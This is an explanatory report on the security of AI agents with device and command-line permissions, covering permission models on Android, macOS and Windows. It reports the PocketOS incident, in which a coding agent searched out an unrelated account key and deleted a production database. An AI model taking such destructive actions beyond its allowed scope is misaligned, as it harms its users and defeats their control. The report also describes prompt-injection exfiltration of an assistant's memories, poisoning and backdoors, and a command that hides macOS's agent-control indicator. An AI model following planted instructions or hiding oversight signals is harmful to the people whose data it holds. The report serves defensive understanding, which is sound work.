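# Security of AI agents with access to operating systems and terminal permissions: privilege misuse, data protection and defence against model poisoning

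## What an agent on a device can reach, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, software tools carry them out, and the results feed into the model's next choice. These tools can read a file, search the web, send an email or run a command. An agent on a phone or computer can change files and send messages directly, whereas a chatbot without tools can only return text, and its mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them.

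*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) names AutoGPT as one of the first widely discussed systems of this kind. Later coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, gained access to a programmer's files and to the command line, the text interface for running programs and changing files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, also connects the model to email, calendars and other personal accounts. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and public records listed more than 100 known vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical.

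### How an agent carries out a task

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only takes in a prompt and produces text, often on a company's remote servers. A surrounding program, the harness, handles the rest of the loop. In *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

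Pirch and colleagues follow one everyday request through the loop. A user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The message arrives through a gateway, which checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The harness then assembles a prompt from the request, general instructions, the recent conversation, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet program) and relevant notes from memory, such as where the user lives.

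The model's first output is structured text that names the weather tool and the location to look up. No tool runs until the harness parses this text and calls the weather service. The harness then appends the forecast to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, whose next output is a request to write the figures to a file. The harness writes the file and appends the result, which may be an error that calls for another attempt. The loop ends and the user gets a reply when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

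OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each request to the model contains the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls and their output, and that a single turn can involve hundreds of these calls. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Codex eventually replaces the long history with a shorter version.

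Two features of the loop matter for security. The first is that the harness, not the model, acts on the device. A line of model output can therefore trigger any action the harness has the rights to perform, unless a check blocks it.

The second is that the model receives everything as one body of text, including the user's request, web pages, file contents and notes from last week. Developers label some of this text with roles, which Bolin describes as marking how much weight each item should carry, with the system's instructions at the top. But these labels only influence the model's output. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the security advice in agents' instruction files, which later text can override. All four agents in their case study mixed trusted and untrusted material in a single context.

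The user also sees only part of what the model processes. The final reply may mention only a finished spreadsheet, and depending on the product and its settings, the user may not see the full record of tool calls.

### Accounts, processes and permissions

An operating system decides what each program may do mainly by checking which user it runs for. A user account is an identity to which the system attaches rights. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. A permission is a right to do one kind of thing, so permission to read a file does not include permission to change it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out many of these ideas and is still a useful guide to the vocabulary.

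On Linux, every process carries numbers that identify a user. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those numbers when the process tries to open a file or use another shared resource. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of the user and group numbers of the process that created it. When a user starts an agent from the command line, the harness inherits that user's numbers from the command-line program, and every command the harness launches inherits them too. Some special programs are exceptions because they switch to a different identity when they start, which is how an ordinary user can temporarily act as an administrator.

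The agent therefore starts with roughly the same access as its user. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The harness can add its own checks, such as asking the user before it runs a command, but these don't change the account's rights.

The weather task needs only one web service and one new file, but an agent that inherits a whole account can also read the user's tax returns and delete her photographs. Under the principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder word it, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates how a privilege was misused. Pirch and colleagues apply the principle to agents, noting that a weather add-on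 does not need access to private email and a spreadsheet add-on does not need an unrestricted command line.

The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to a calculator, whose job is known when it is installed. The agent's job changes with every request, so either someone adjusts its permissions for each task or it has enough permissions for any task it might receive.

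On Android phones, each app runs in a sandbox, an enforced boundary around what a process can reach. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that each app gets its own user ID and its own process. By default, one app cannot read another's data, even though the same person owns both. An agent installed as an ordinary Android app can therefore reach little until the system or the user grants it more access. The stakes also depend on the setting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a corporate laptop inside a company network, where an agent has access to different data than it would on a personal phone.

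Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorizations a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. An agent that runs under its user's account inherits her permissions, and the two count as one principal. The kernel applies the same check to a deletion the user wanted and to one she would have stopped. Privilege misuse, the use of a granted permission for something the user did not intend, can therefore pass every permission check on the machine.

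Pirch and colleagues propose treating the agent itself as a small operating system. In this comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel, and the tools are the controlled calls through which programs request services from the kernel. A real kernel enforces its boundaries from beneath the programs it controls. Many agents like OpenClaw lack this separation, which is a weakness, because the model's output, tools, memory and file access all share one zone of trust inside a single application.

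### Two meanings of "terminal"

In English-language computing, "terminal" usually means the command line, the window in which people type commands. The word once referred to a machine that is now mostly out of use. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, describe a user who communicates with a shared computer through a "typewriter terminal".

Chinese policy texts use "terminal" (终端) to mean the end device. The State Council, the executive branch of China's central government, calls for the development of smart terminals (智能终端) in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). These include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. The document sets targets of more than 70% penetration for new-generation smart terminals and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

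"Terminal permissions" can mean the right to run commands or the rights an agent holds on a phone or in a car. This report covers both, using "command line" for the first and "device" for the second. On a laptop the two overlap, because the command line is one of the most powerful ways to reach everything else on the device. On a phone, an agent more often works through apps and the screen.

### Three sources of harm

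Some harm involves no attacker. The model may misread a request, pick the wrong folder or overwrite last year's spreadsheet with this year's. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small error early in a long task can lead to an action with serious consequences later, because each step builds on the one before. Claude Code lets the user reverse some of these errors by saving a copy of a file before editing it. Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote systems, such as a change to an online database.

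In other cases an attacker steers the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker can put them in a web page, an email or a shared document, and needs no account on the victim's device. Qi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a blurred line between data and instructions. They cite EchoLeak, a now-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

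Harm can also come from a component, such as an add-on, that someone tampered with before the user relied on it. Add-ons are third-party skills, plugins or connectors that give an agent new instructions or tools. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Three other attacks of this type are called poisoning.

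Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker does not need access to the model, because the developer trains it on the poisoned data.

Model poisoning means tampering with a trained model, or with a pre-trained component that other developers build on. Everyone who then downloads the model or component receives the altered version.

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in the memory an agent keeps between sessions. The agent then loads them in later conversations, even after the user has closed the page or message that contained them.

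Data poisoning and model poisoning can both leave a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. A backdoored model can behave normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Memory poisoning falls under two of the sources of harm, since it often begins with a prompt injection and ends with a corrupted component.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the subject differently, grouping the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability. A single incident can easily fall under several of those headings. Sorting by origin is useful because the origin determines where to look for the cause. For example, replacing the model with a clean copy can fix a backdoor, but hostile emails need a separate filter. Tight permissions help in all of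 these cases, because damage on the device has to go through a tool that the harness runs.

### Where harm enters the lifecycle

Threats to an agent start during development, well before anyone installs it. *Development-time threats*, from the software-security organization OWASP, lists training data, test data, model parameters (the numbers that training sets) and technical documentation among the sensitive material that developers must protect. The table covers the stages from development to the agent's removal.

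| Stage | What happens | How harm can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather text, code and examples of tasks | Data poisoning |
| Training | Developers produce a model, often from an existing one | Poisoned data takes effect; a poisoned base model passes on its flaws; the model learns habits that later cause errors |
| Distribution | Developers publish models, agent software and add-ons | Model poisoning; malicious or altered software |
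| Installation | The user sets up the agent, connects accounts and grants permissions | Malicious add-ons; permissions broader than the work requires |
| Use | The agent loop runs | The agent's own errors; prompt injection; memory poisoning |
| Updating | Developers replace models, software or add-ons | Fresh tampering; new errors in a product that used to work |
| Retirement | The user or company stops using the agent | Leftover permissions, credentials and stored data |

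People often notice harm at a later stage than the one where it entered. Poisoned training data may have no visible effect until months later, when the agent, now under a different company's control, encounters the trigger on a user's computer.

The stages also overlap in practice. Bolin explains that some outside services connected to Codex can change their list of tools during a conversation, so an update can happen in the middle of a task. Ordinary use can also act like continuing installation, because what an agent saves to memory can be loaded in later sessions. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses a long conversation, it may carry malicious text into what it keeps.

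Governments have begun to address safety at more than one stage of an agent's life. China's implementation opinions on agents, in a translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, require safety throughout development, deployment and promotion. The Australian Signals Directorate organizes its advice around designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, with no separate heading for retiring them.

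A retired agent is easy to overlook because it no longer does anything, but its records and account keys may remain. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to an unencrypted text file on the user's machine, and agents like OpenClaw hold keys to their users' other accounts. Deleting the program does not by itself cancel a key to an email or calendar service, so the user has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

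## How phones and computers give agents their permissions

Android's sandbox keeps each app's data apart, so an agent on a phone needs a way into other apps before it can order a taxi or answer a message. It can call an interface that the other app's developer has published, use the accessibility services that phones provide for people with disabilities, or hold a system permission that lets it simulate touches on the screen. The app's developer controls access through the interface, the user is supposed to control accessibility access, and the phone's manufacturer controls system-level input. Disputes about an agent's permissions are therefore often about which of the three gets to decide.

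### Interfaces that apps offer

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that one program will answer for another. A restaurant app might accept one request to list the tables available on Friday and another to book one. The agent receives the list but none of the app's other data. These requests arrive by a different path from a person's taps, so the developer can tell that software sent them and can log, limit or refuse them.

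Many developers would rather not open their apps in this way. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that apps that do so can lose data, traffic and advertising revenue. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives developers a common format for connecting agents to their services, but it only helps where they adopt it. In China, the mapping app Gaode Map and the office app Feishu have adopted it. Meituan, which sells tickets and restaurant bookings, has not, so an agent planning an evening out may find the theater but be unable to buy tickets.

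According to Sacks, the agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones works mainly through interfaces that the top 200 apps in the app store have opened to it. Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and taps it as a person would.

Even a well-made interface leaves open which actions need the user's approval. Few people would want an agent to treat changing a password like looking up free restaurant tables, though each may be a single request. Apple's App Intents system lets developers describe actions that the Siri assistant can take inside their apps. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question on Apple's developer site, a developer asks whether an app can mark an action as requiring explicit approval or whether developers have to build their own confirmation screens. The developer also asks whether an app can declare how risky an action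 is in a form that the system will act on.

### Accessibility services

A screen reader speaks the words on a phone's display to a blind user, and a voice-control program presses buttons for someone who can't use their hands. Both need to read and operate the screen in every app, and accessibility services let them do this. An agent needs the same abilities, so its developers can use these services when an app has no programming interface.

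On Android, the user normally turns on an accessibility service in the settings, and that one switch covers all apps. An app can check whether such a service is running, but the check doesn't show whether a person or a program made a particular tap. An app that stopped working whenever any accessibility service was running would also shut out disabled users.

The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank affiliated with the media group Southern Finance Omnimedia, evaluated six smartphones with AI agents and interviewed manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars. Sacks reports that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying the user. They could then see everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and could click, long-press and swipe. Some phones turned the permissions off after the task, but others left them on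 after using them to hail a ride with the Didi app.

Privacy experts who spoke to the institute said that, in theory, phones should notify users and ask for their consent before the feature starts, and give them a switch to monitor and stop it. The study called the actual situation "rather chaotic".

Six phones are too small a sample to show how common each fault is across the market, but the test casts doubt on the idea that the user controls accessibility. An independent developer has to persuade the user to open the settings and turn the service on, whereas an assistant that comes with the phone may have enough system rights to turn it on without asking. If the phone then leaves the service on after a taxi ride, an idle program has access to the next banking session.

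### System-level input and the Doubao phone

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, got around other apps' reluctance by going to the Chinese phone manufacturer ZTE. On December 1, 2025, it launched the Doubao Mobile Assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was meant for developers and industry professionals. It sold out immediately, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). A demonstration video showed the assistant booking restaurants and comparing prices across competing shopping apps such as Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo.

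It could do this because the phone gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) cites industry technicians who said that manufacturers typically reserve this permission for their own system components, and that it allows the assistant to read the screen and simulate a user's clicks. The permission's name refers only to the simulated clicks. A program with this permission can insert taps and key presses into the input that normally comes from the touchscreen. An ordinary app can't obtain it by asking the user, because Android gives it only to software digitally signed by the manufacturer.

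A tap from the assistant therefore looks the same to an app as a tap from a person. Sacks reports that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. This matters because much of their fraud protection assumes that the customer is pressing "confirm".

Within two days, on December 3, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payments app that most people in China depend on, had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. They saw a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed instructions to disable the assistant before continuing. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security controls. The restrictions soon spread to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and payment app Alipay, and to Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

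ByteDance's Doubao team replied on the social network Weibo that no hacking was involved. It said that the user has to authorize the assistant before it can use the permission, and that the assistant doesn't act for the user in payments or identity checks or store screen content in the cloud for training. The assistant does send images of the screen to ByteDance's servers while it works, which raised separate privacy questions. However, Caixin reports that the company disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and later limited what it could do in financial and gaming apps, citing security and fairness. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the matter denied this, according to TechNode.

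Defenders of the phone thought the app companies were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Apps like Taobao make money by keeping people inside them, and a user whose assistant compares three shops may never open any of them. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Lv and colleagues that internet companies see data as their lifeline and don't want third-party apps to gain high-level permissions. Tencent had been in similar disputes before. In 2017 it complained to regulators about a Huawei phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from two rival office apps, citing privacy.

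The two explanations are compatible. The banks' difficulty was real whatever anyone's motives were, since an app that can't identify an agent can't apply different rules to it. But Alipay lets agents reach food delivery and financial services inside its app through its own portal, Zhixiabao. That suggests the company objects mainly to agents it doesn't control. On the day the phone launched, a Chinese industry committee published guidelines that supported the apps in one respect, by prohibiting agents from simulating a user to get past another app's verification.

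Other manufacturers could grant the same permission. Sacks, writing in March 2026, found no rule against it and said that ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and others. But Caixin reports that most of the phone makers ByteDance had approached by December 2025 had refused such deep access because of competition and data security. Many prefer to build their own assistants. The research firm QuestMobile counted 535 million users of the assistants from China's top six phone makers in September 2025, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps.

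### How a Mac asks for consent

On a Mac, the user makes most of these decisions, one kind of data at a time. Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent before it opens files in the Documents, Downloads or Desktop folders, in iCloud Drive or on network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Other kinds of data, such as contacts, have their own dialogs, in which the developer gives a reason for the request.

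A later version, macOS Sonoma, extended the rule to data that belongs to other apps. According to WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy*, a summary of a session at Apple's developer conference, the system asks the user for permission when one app tries to read another's protected data, and the permission lasts only until the app closes. The system doesn't ask when both apps come from the same developer or when the user picks the file in an "open" window.

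Two permissions are much broader than this. An app with Full Disk Access can read nearly all the files on the Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history, and skips the prompts about other apps' data. Accessibility, as on a phone, lets a program operate other apps. In macOS 27.2, Apple offered this kind of control under a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's description of what an app could do once a user turned it on, which includes sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app.

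An agent might use Full Disk Access to search years of correspondence for a flight number, and control of other apps to change the booking. The two permissions overlap, because an agent that can operate the mail program can also read what the program displays.

Michael Tsai, who develops Mac software, described the faults of the older arrangement in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026). An app could not ask for Full Disk Access or check whether it had it, so each developer wrote instructions that sent the user deep into the system's settings. The permission was also all or nothing. Tsai's spam filter needs to read mail, but the permission also exposes browsing history. The user had no way to see what an app had done with its access. All but one of Tsai's apps use the permission, and he thinks this is part of the problem, because a dishonest app doesn't stand out when so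 many harmless ones need full access.

### Apple's changes of 2026

macOS 27 tightened the protection of apps' data without much publicity. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a user who discovered that the command-line program Terminal could no longer open the folder where the browser Firefox keeps its data. Earlier versions of macOS had guarded the data of apps that run in Apple's sandbox. The new version does the same for a list of other apps that Apple has chosen, and Apple can update the list remotely. The list has gaps: the data of MacPass, a password manager, remained open to any program.

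The same release moved the database that records the user's privacy choices, so a program with Full Disk Access can no longer alter it to change the user's other privacy settings. Some users objected to the folder protection. One commenter pointed out that people are meant to edit some of Firefox's files by hand and that macOS offers no way to opt out.

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It promised additional controls, partly because "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially" as AI agents become more capable and autonomous. Apple also said that an app that reads someone's messages compromises the privacy of the people they write to as well, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple tightens macOS disk access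 as AI agents become more powerful*.

Some developers connected the warning to Muse, an AI app from Meta. A journalist had reported that Muse could read his messages, though he maintained that he had not given it Full Disk Access. The developer Jeff Johnson recorded the app's first run on a virtual Mac. The recording shows that Muse can open the relevant settings page, but the user has to grant the permission there by hand. Johnson argued that if Muse could read the messages without this permission, macOS would have a serious unknown flaw. Tsai thinks it more likely that the journalist had enabled the permission and either forgot or didn't understand what he was doing. In that case, the system worked as Apple designed it, but a professional technology writer still didn't know what he had agreed to.

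In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, Voorhees (2026) called Apple's claim that Full Disk Access exists for backup apps "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with this permission on his own laptop made backups. The others included app launchers, a news reader, one of Apple's own image editors and a football game. Voorhees agreed with Apple about the danger from agents, but worried that the planned controls would harm ordinary software.

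#### The split permission in macOS 27.3

The details came on November 16 with the second test version, or beta, of macOS 27.3. Apple divided "Device Control and Data Access" into two permissions:

- **Accessibility** is now specifically for assistive technologies such as screen readers and voice control. Developers of these apps apply to Apple for an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a particular app.
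- **System & App Protection Override** is for apps that control other apps or automate tasks, which describes most agents. The user can name the apps that an agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages.

The user can instead let an agent bypass the protections completely. Apple warns in a support document that the agent can then control the whole Mac, see every window, including background ones, and capture every keystroke (quoted in Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

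Full Disk Access gained a similar choice. When a user adds an app, macOS now suggests the "Choose Folders" button. To grant access to everything, the user has to click a separate red button for each type of data, then turn the permission on and enter a password (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

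Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, explains that Apple's changes apply only to new permission requests and leave existing permissions in place. Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply for entitlements that preserve the old, simpler steps for new installations. For now, the known apps in these groups keep the old steps without applying.

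These exemptions make sense for a blind user whose screen reader would otherwise stop working. But keeping every old grant also lets an agent that received Full Disk Access in September retain it, even if its user never understood the request. The people Apple was worried about in October will see the new warnings only if they remove the permission and grant it again.

#### Objections from developers and testers

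Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, found the new settings confusing. Apple had promised a single method for granting permissions, but users still had to visit separate pages for files, automation and control. The word "control" appeared on more than one page with different meanings. The Accessibility page still warned that apps could control other apps as if they were the user, so it was hard to tell what the split had separated.

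Tsai's more basic complaint was that, in the second beta, an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had chosen. He also wanted a read-only option, since he would share data more readily with a program that could not damage it. This option would suit agents particularly well, because an agent that only needs to find an invoice does not need permission to delete it. Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubted that apps would cope with every combination of choices users might make, or that users would understand the consequences.

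Heavy users of agents worried instead that the controls would get in their way. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had wanted fewer permission alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision. He summed up Apple's answer as "I hear you, here's some new scary alerts". He also pointed out that he could not leave an agent to build apps unattended even on a system with no data to protect. His case is a fair test of the design, because keeping data off the machine is a sensible precaution and macOS does not relax its controls in response.

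Several testers complained that they could not dismiss the menu bar indicator, which stays visible for trusted tools such as window managers. A command that hides it soon appeared as a workaround, but this weakens the indicator as a safeguard because an agent with command-line access might be able to run the same command.

Another objection is that it is convenient for Apple to discourage people from trusting other companies' agents, when Siri has comparable access and never goes through the same screens. Viticci has some sympathy for this argument, but he still judged the new system better than the old one, because cautious users can now limit an agent to certain folders instead of choosing between everything and nothing. Hackett called the new system "a solid balance". Viticci thinks the finer settings may lead more people to install agents.

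Apple answered part of the criticism in the third beta, in early December. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could reach. A number like 48,000 may inform a user better than a row of red buttons. These features are still in testing, and Apple may change them before release.

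### Separate accounts on Windows

Apple attaches its permissions to an app that runs under the user's own account. In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview to Windows Insider testers in which an agent ran under a separate standard account, inside a workspace with its own desktop. The user could keep using the computer while the agent worked. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

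A separate account makes the agent a principal in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. Windows can then give the agent different rights from its user, and a log can record which of them deleted a file.

How much a separate account helps depends on which files the user shares with the agent. An agent that sorts photographs needs access to them, and a separate account won't stop it from deleting the wrong ones. But the account can keep the agent from mistakenly deleting tax returns in a folder the user never shared.

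### What command-line agents inherit

Most command-line agents have no such account and inherit the rights of the person who launched them. On a Mac, the consent system adds some limits, but it generally treats a command as part of the app that started it. If a user gave Terminal Full Disk Access to fix an unrelated problem, an agent she starts from Terminal a year later also has it, without a new prompt.

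OpenClaw, for example, has access to its user's online accounts and, by default, also executes commands with the user's rights. Sacks quotes the AI strategist Nate Jones, who says that an agent has to read files and use credentials to be useful, but that "broad permissions create a massive attack surface".

Two features of the early versions made this worse. One was that OpenClaw's gateway, which is supposed to turn away strangers' messages, trusted connections from the same computer. This is reasonable for a program on a laptop, but some users had placed the gateway behind another program that forwarded outside traffic to it, which made strangers' connections look local. A stranger who found such a gateway could read the owner's conversations and give the agent instructions. In January 2026, security researchers found many gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. The remedy is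 to keep the gateway off the public internet and to require a password or key for every connection, including local ones.

The other was that OpenClaw stored the keys to its user's accounts in plaintext (unencrypted) files in her home folder. Any other program running under her account could read them, because the operating system normally lets a user's programs open that user's files. A thief who copied the files could then use the accounts from another computer without the agent. Changing the keys at each service is the only reliable remedy after such a theft, and storing them in the operating system's encrypted keychain makes the theft harder.

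Neither weakness required an error by the AI model. Both came from ordinary decisions about software that would have mattered less in a program with narrower access. (Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw were a separate problem, and so is the question of how well a sandbox can contain an agent like this.)

### The routes compared

The table shows which permissions each route gives an agent and how the user can revoke them. The Mac entries include the macOS 27.3 features that Apple is still testing, and the Windows entry describes the November 2025 preview.

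| Route | Data the agent can read | Actions it can take | How the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| App interface | What the app's developer offers | Requests that the developer accepts | The user disconnects the agent, or the developer closes the interface |
| Phone accessibility service | Whatever is on the screen, in any app | Taps, long presses and swipes | The user turns the service off in settings, though some built-in assistants turn it on unasked |
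| System-level input (Doubao phone) | Whatever is on the screen, in any app | Taps that apps can't tell from a person's | The user withdraws the assistant's authorization; the permission itself stays until the manufacturer removes it |
| Mac folder consent | Files in the approved folders | Changing and deleting those files | The user removes it in Privacy & Security settings |
| Mac Full Disk Access | Nearly all files, including mail, messages and browsing history | Changing and deleting those files | The user removes it in the same settings, or limits it to chosen folders |
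| Mac System & App Protection Override | What the chosen apps display or, with protections bypassed, all data and every keystroke | Operating the chosen apps or the whole Mac | The user removes it in the same settings |
| Windows agent account | Folders that the user shares with the agent | Using apps in its own workspace and changing shared files | The user stops sharing the folders, or an administrator turns the feature off |
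| Command line under the user's account | Nearly every file that the user can open | Almost any command that the user can run | No single switch: the user stops the agent and cancels its keys at each service |

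## How granted permissions are misused

Programmers encountered the misuse of granted permissions decades before AI agents existed. In one form, called the confused deputy, someone gets a program to use a permission that they lack themselves.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare had let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too.

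A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the compiler's output had been correct until Tymshare gave the program an extra right. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own license, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Protecting the billing file by name would have left out the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare eventually let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed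 more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software-security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's idea to AI agents and predicts that they will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". An agent that reads email is a good example, because the sender of an email has no rights on the recipient's computer, while the agent may have nearly all of the recipient's rights.

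An agent's permissions are harder to separate than the compiler's. One part of the compiler wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could assign a different authority to each. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one text, and the tool request it produces carries no record of which of them led to it. Even a harness with one set of permissions for the user and another for the email would have no way to determine which to apply, unless its designers had kept the two kinds of text apart from the start.

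### How a prompt injection works

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a shared folder, where an attacker has put a document containing instructions for the agent. The harness opens the document, as the user has allowed it to, and the instructions become part of the model's context. The model may then produce a request to open a different file, perhaps one that contains passwords, and another to send its contents to an outside address. The harness has permission for all of these steps. The user may still get a correct total and notice nothing.

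Data theft by prompt injection requires an agent that can read private data, takes in text from an untrusted source and can send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who wants to cause damage needs less, because an agent can delete files or run harmful commands without sending any information out.

Willison (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul found a hole in the defenses of Anthropic's Claude chat assistant. The private data at risk was Claude's memories of the user's earlier conversations. The hostile text could come from a web page that Claude opened with its tool for fetching pages. The same tool could also leak the memories, because the address a program requests can carry information to whoever runs the site.

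Anthropic had anticipated this and restricted the tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. If hostile text led the model to compose a new address containing the user's secrets, the tool would refuse to open it. Paul's loophole was in a further exception to that rule. The attack relied on the model's susceptibility to planted instructions, but the leak also required an ordinary software flaw, which a developer can fix by removing the exception.

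Willison (2025) had already praised the strictest form of this rule, which stops the tool from opening any address the model makes up, as the best protection against common thefts of this kind. But he pointed out that the developer version of the tool trusts addresses in the user's messages, and many applications paste outside material into those messages before sending them to the model. An address from a stranger's document then arrives with the user's authority, much as the name of the billing file did at Tymshare.

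Restricting one fetching tool would achieve much less for an agent with command-line access, because many ordinary commands can also contact the internet. The limit has to cover every program the agent can start.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. Two people with direct knowledge of the incident, on opposite sides of the dispute that followed, published accounts of it. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database.

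The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, searched for a key that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this key to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request to Railway, which Crane says took nine seconds.

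Crane let the agent read files, and one of them contained a key to his whole Railway account. This gave the agent the right to delete his database, which he had never intended. In practice, an agent has the rights attached to every key it can read, even if nobody has listed them.

The accounts differ on who was to blame for the key's broad access. Crane says that Railway's keys couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so every key had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. He describes limiting a key to one environment as a further option, so a single-project key might still not have protected PocketOS if it covered both the test and live environments.

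They also differ on the backups. Crane believed that Railway's backups had disappeared with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, renters were arriving at his customers' counters to collect cars for which there was no booking. He spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

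Railway did eventually recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Later accounts that rely only on Crane's post therefore overstate the permanent loss, although his customers did face disruption that Saturday.

The mistake did so much damage because Railway deleted a volume immediately when a program requested it, although a person who deleted one through its website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request and to backups.

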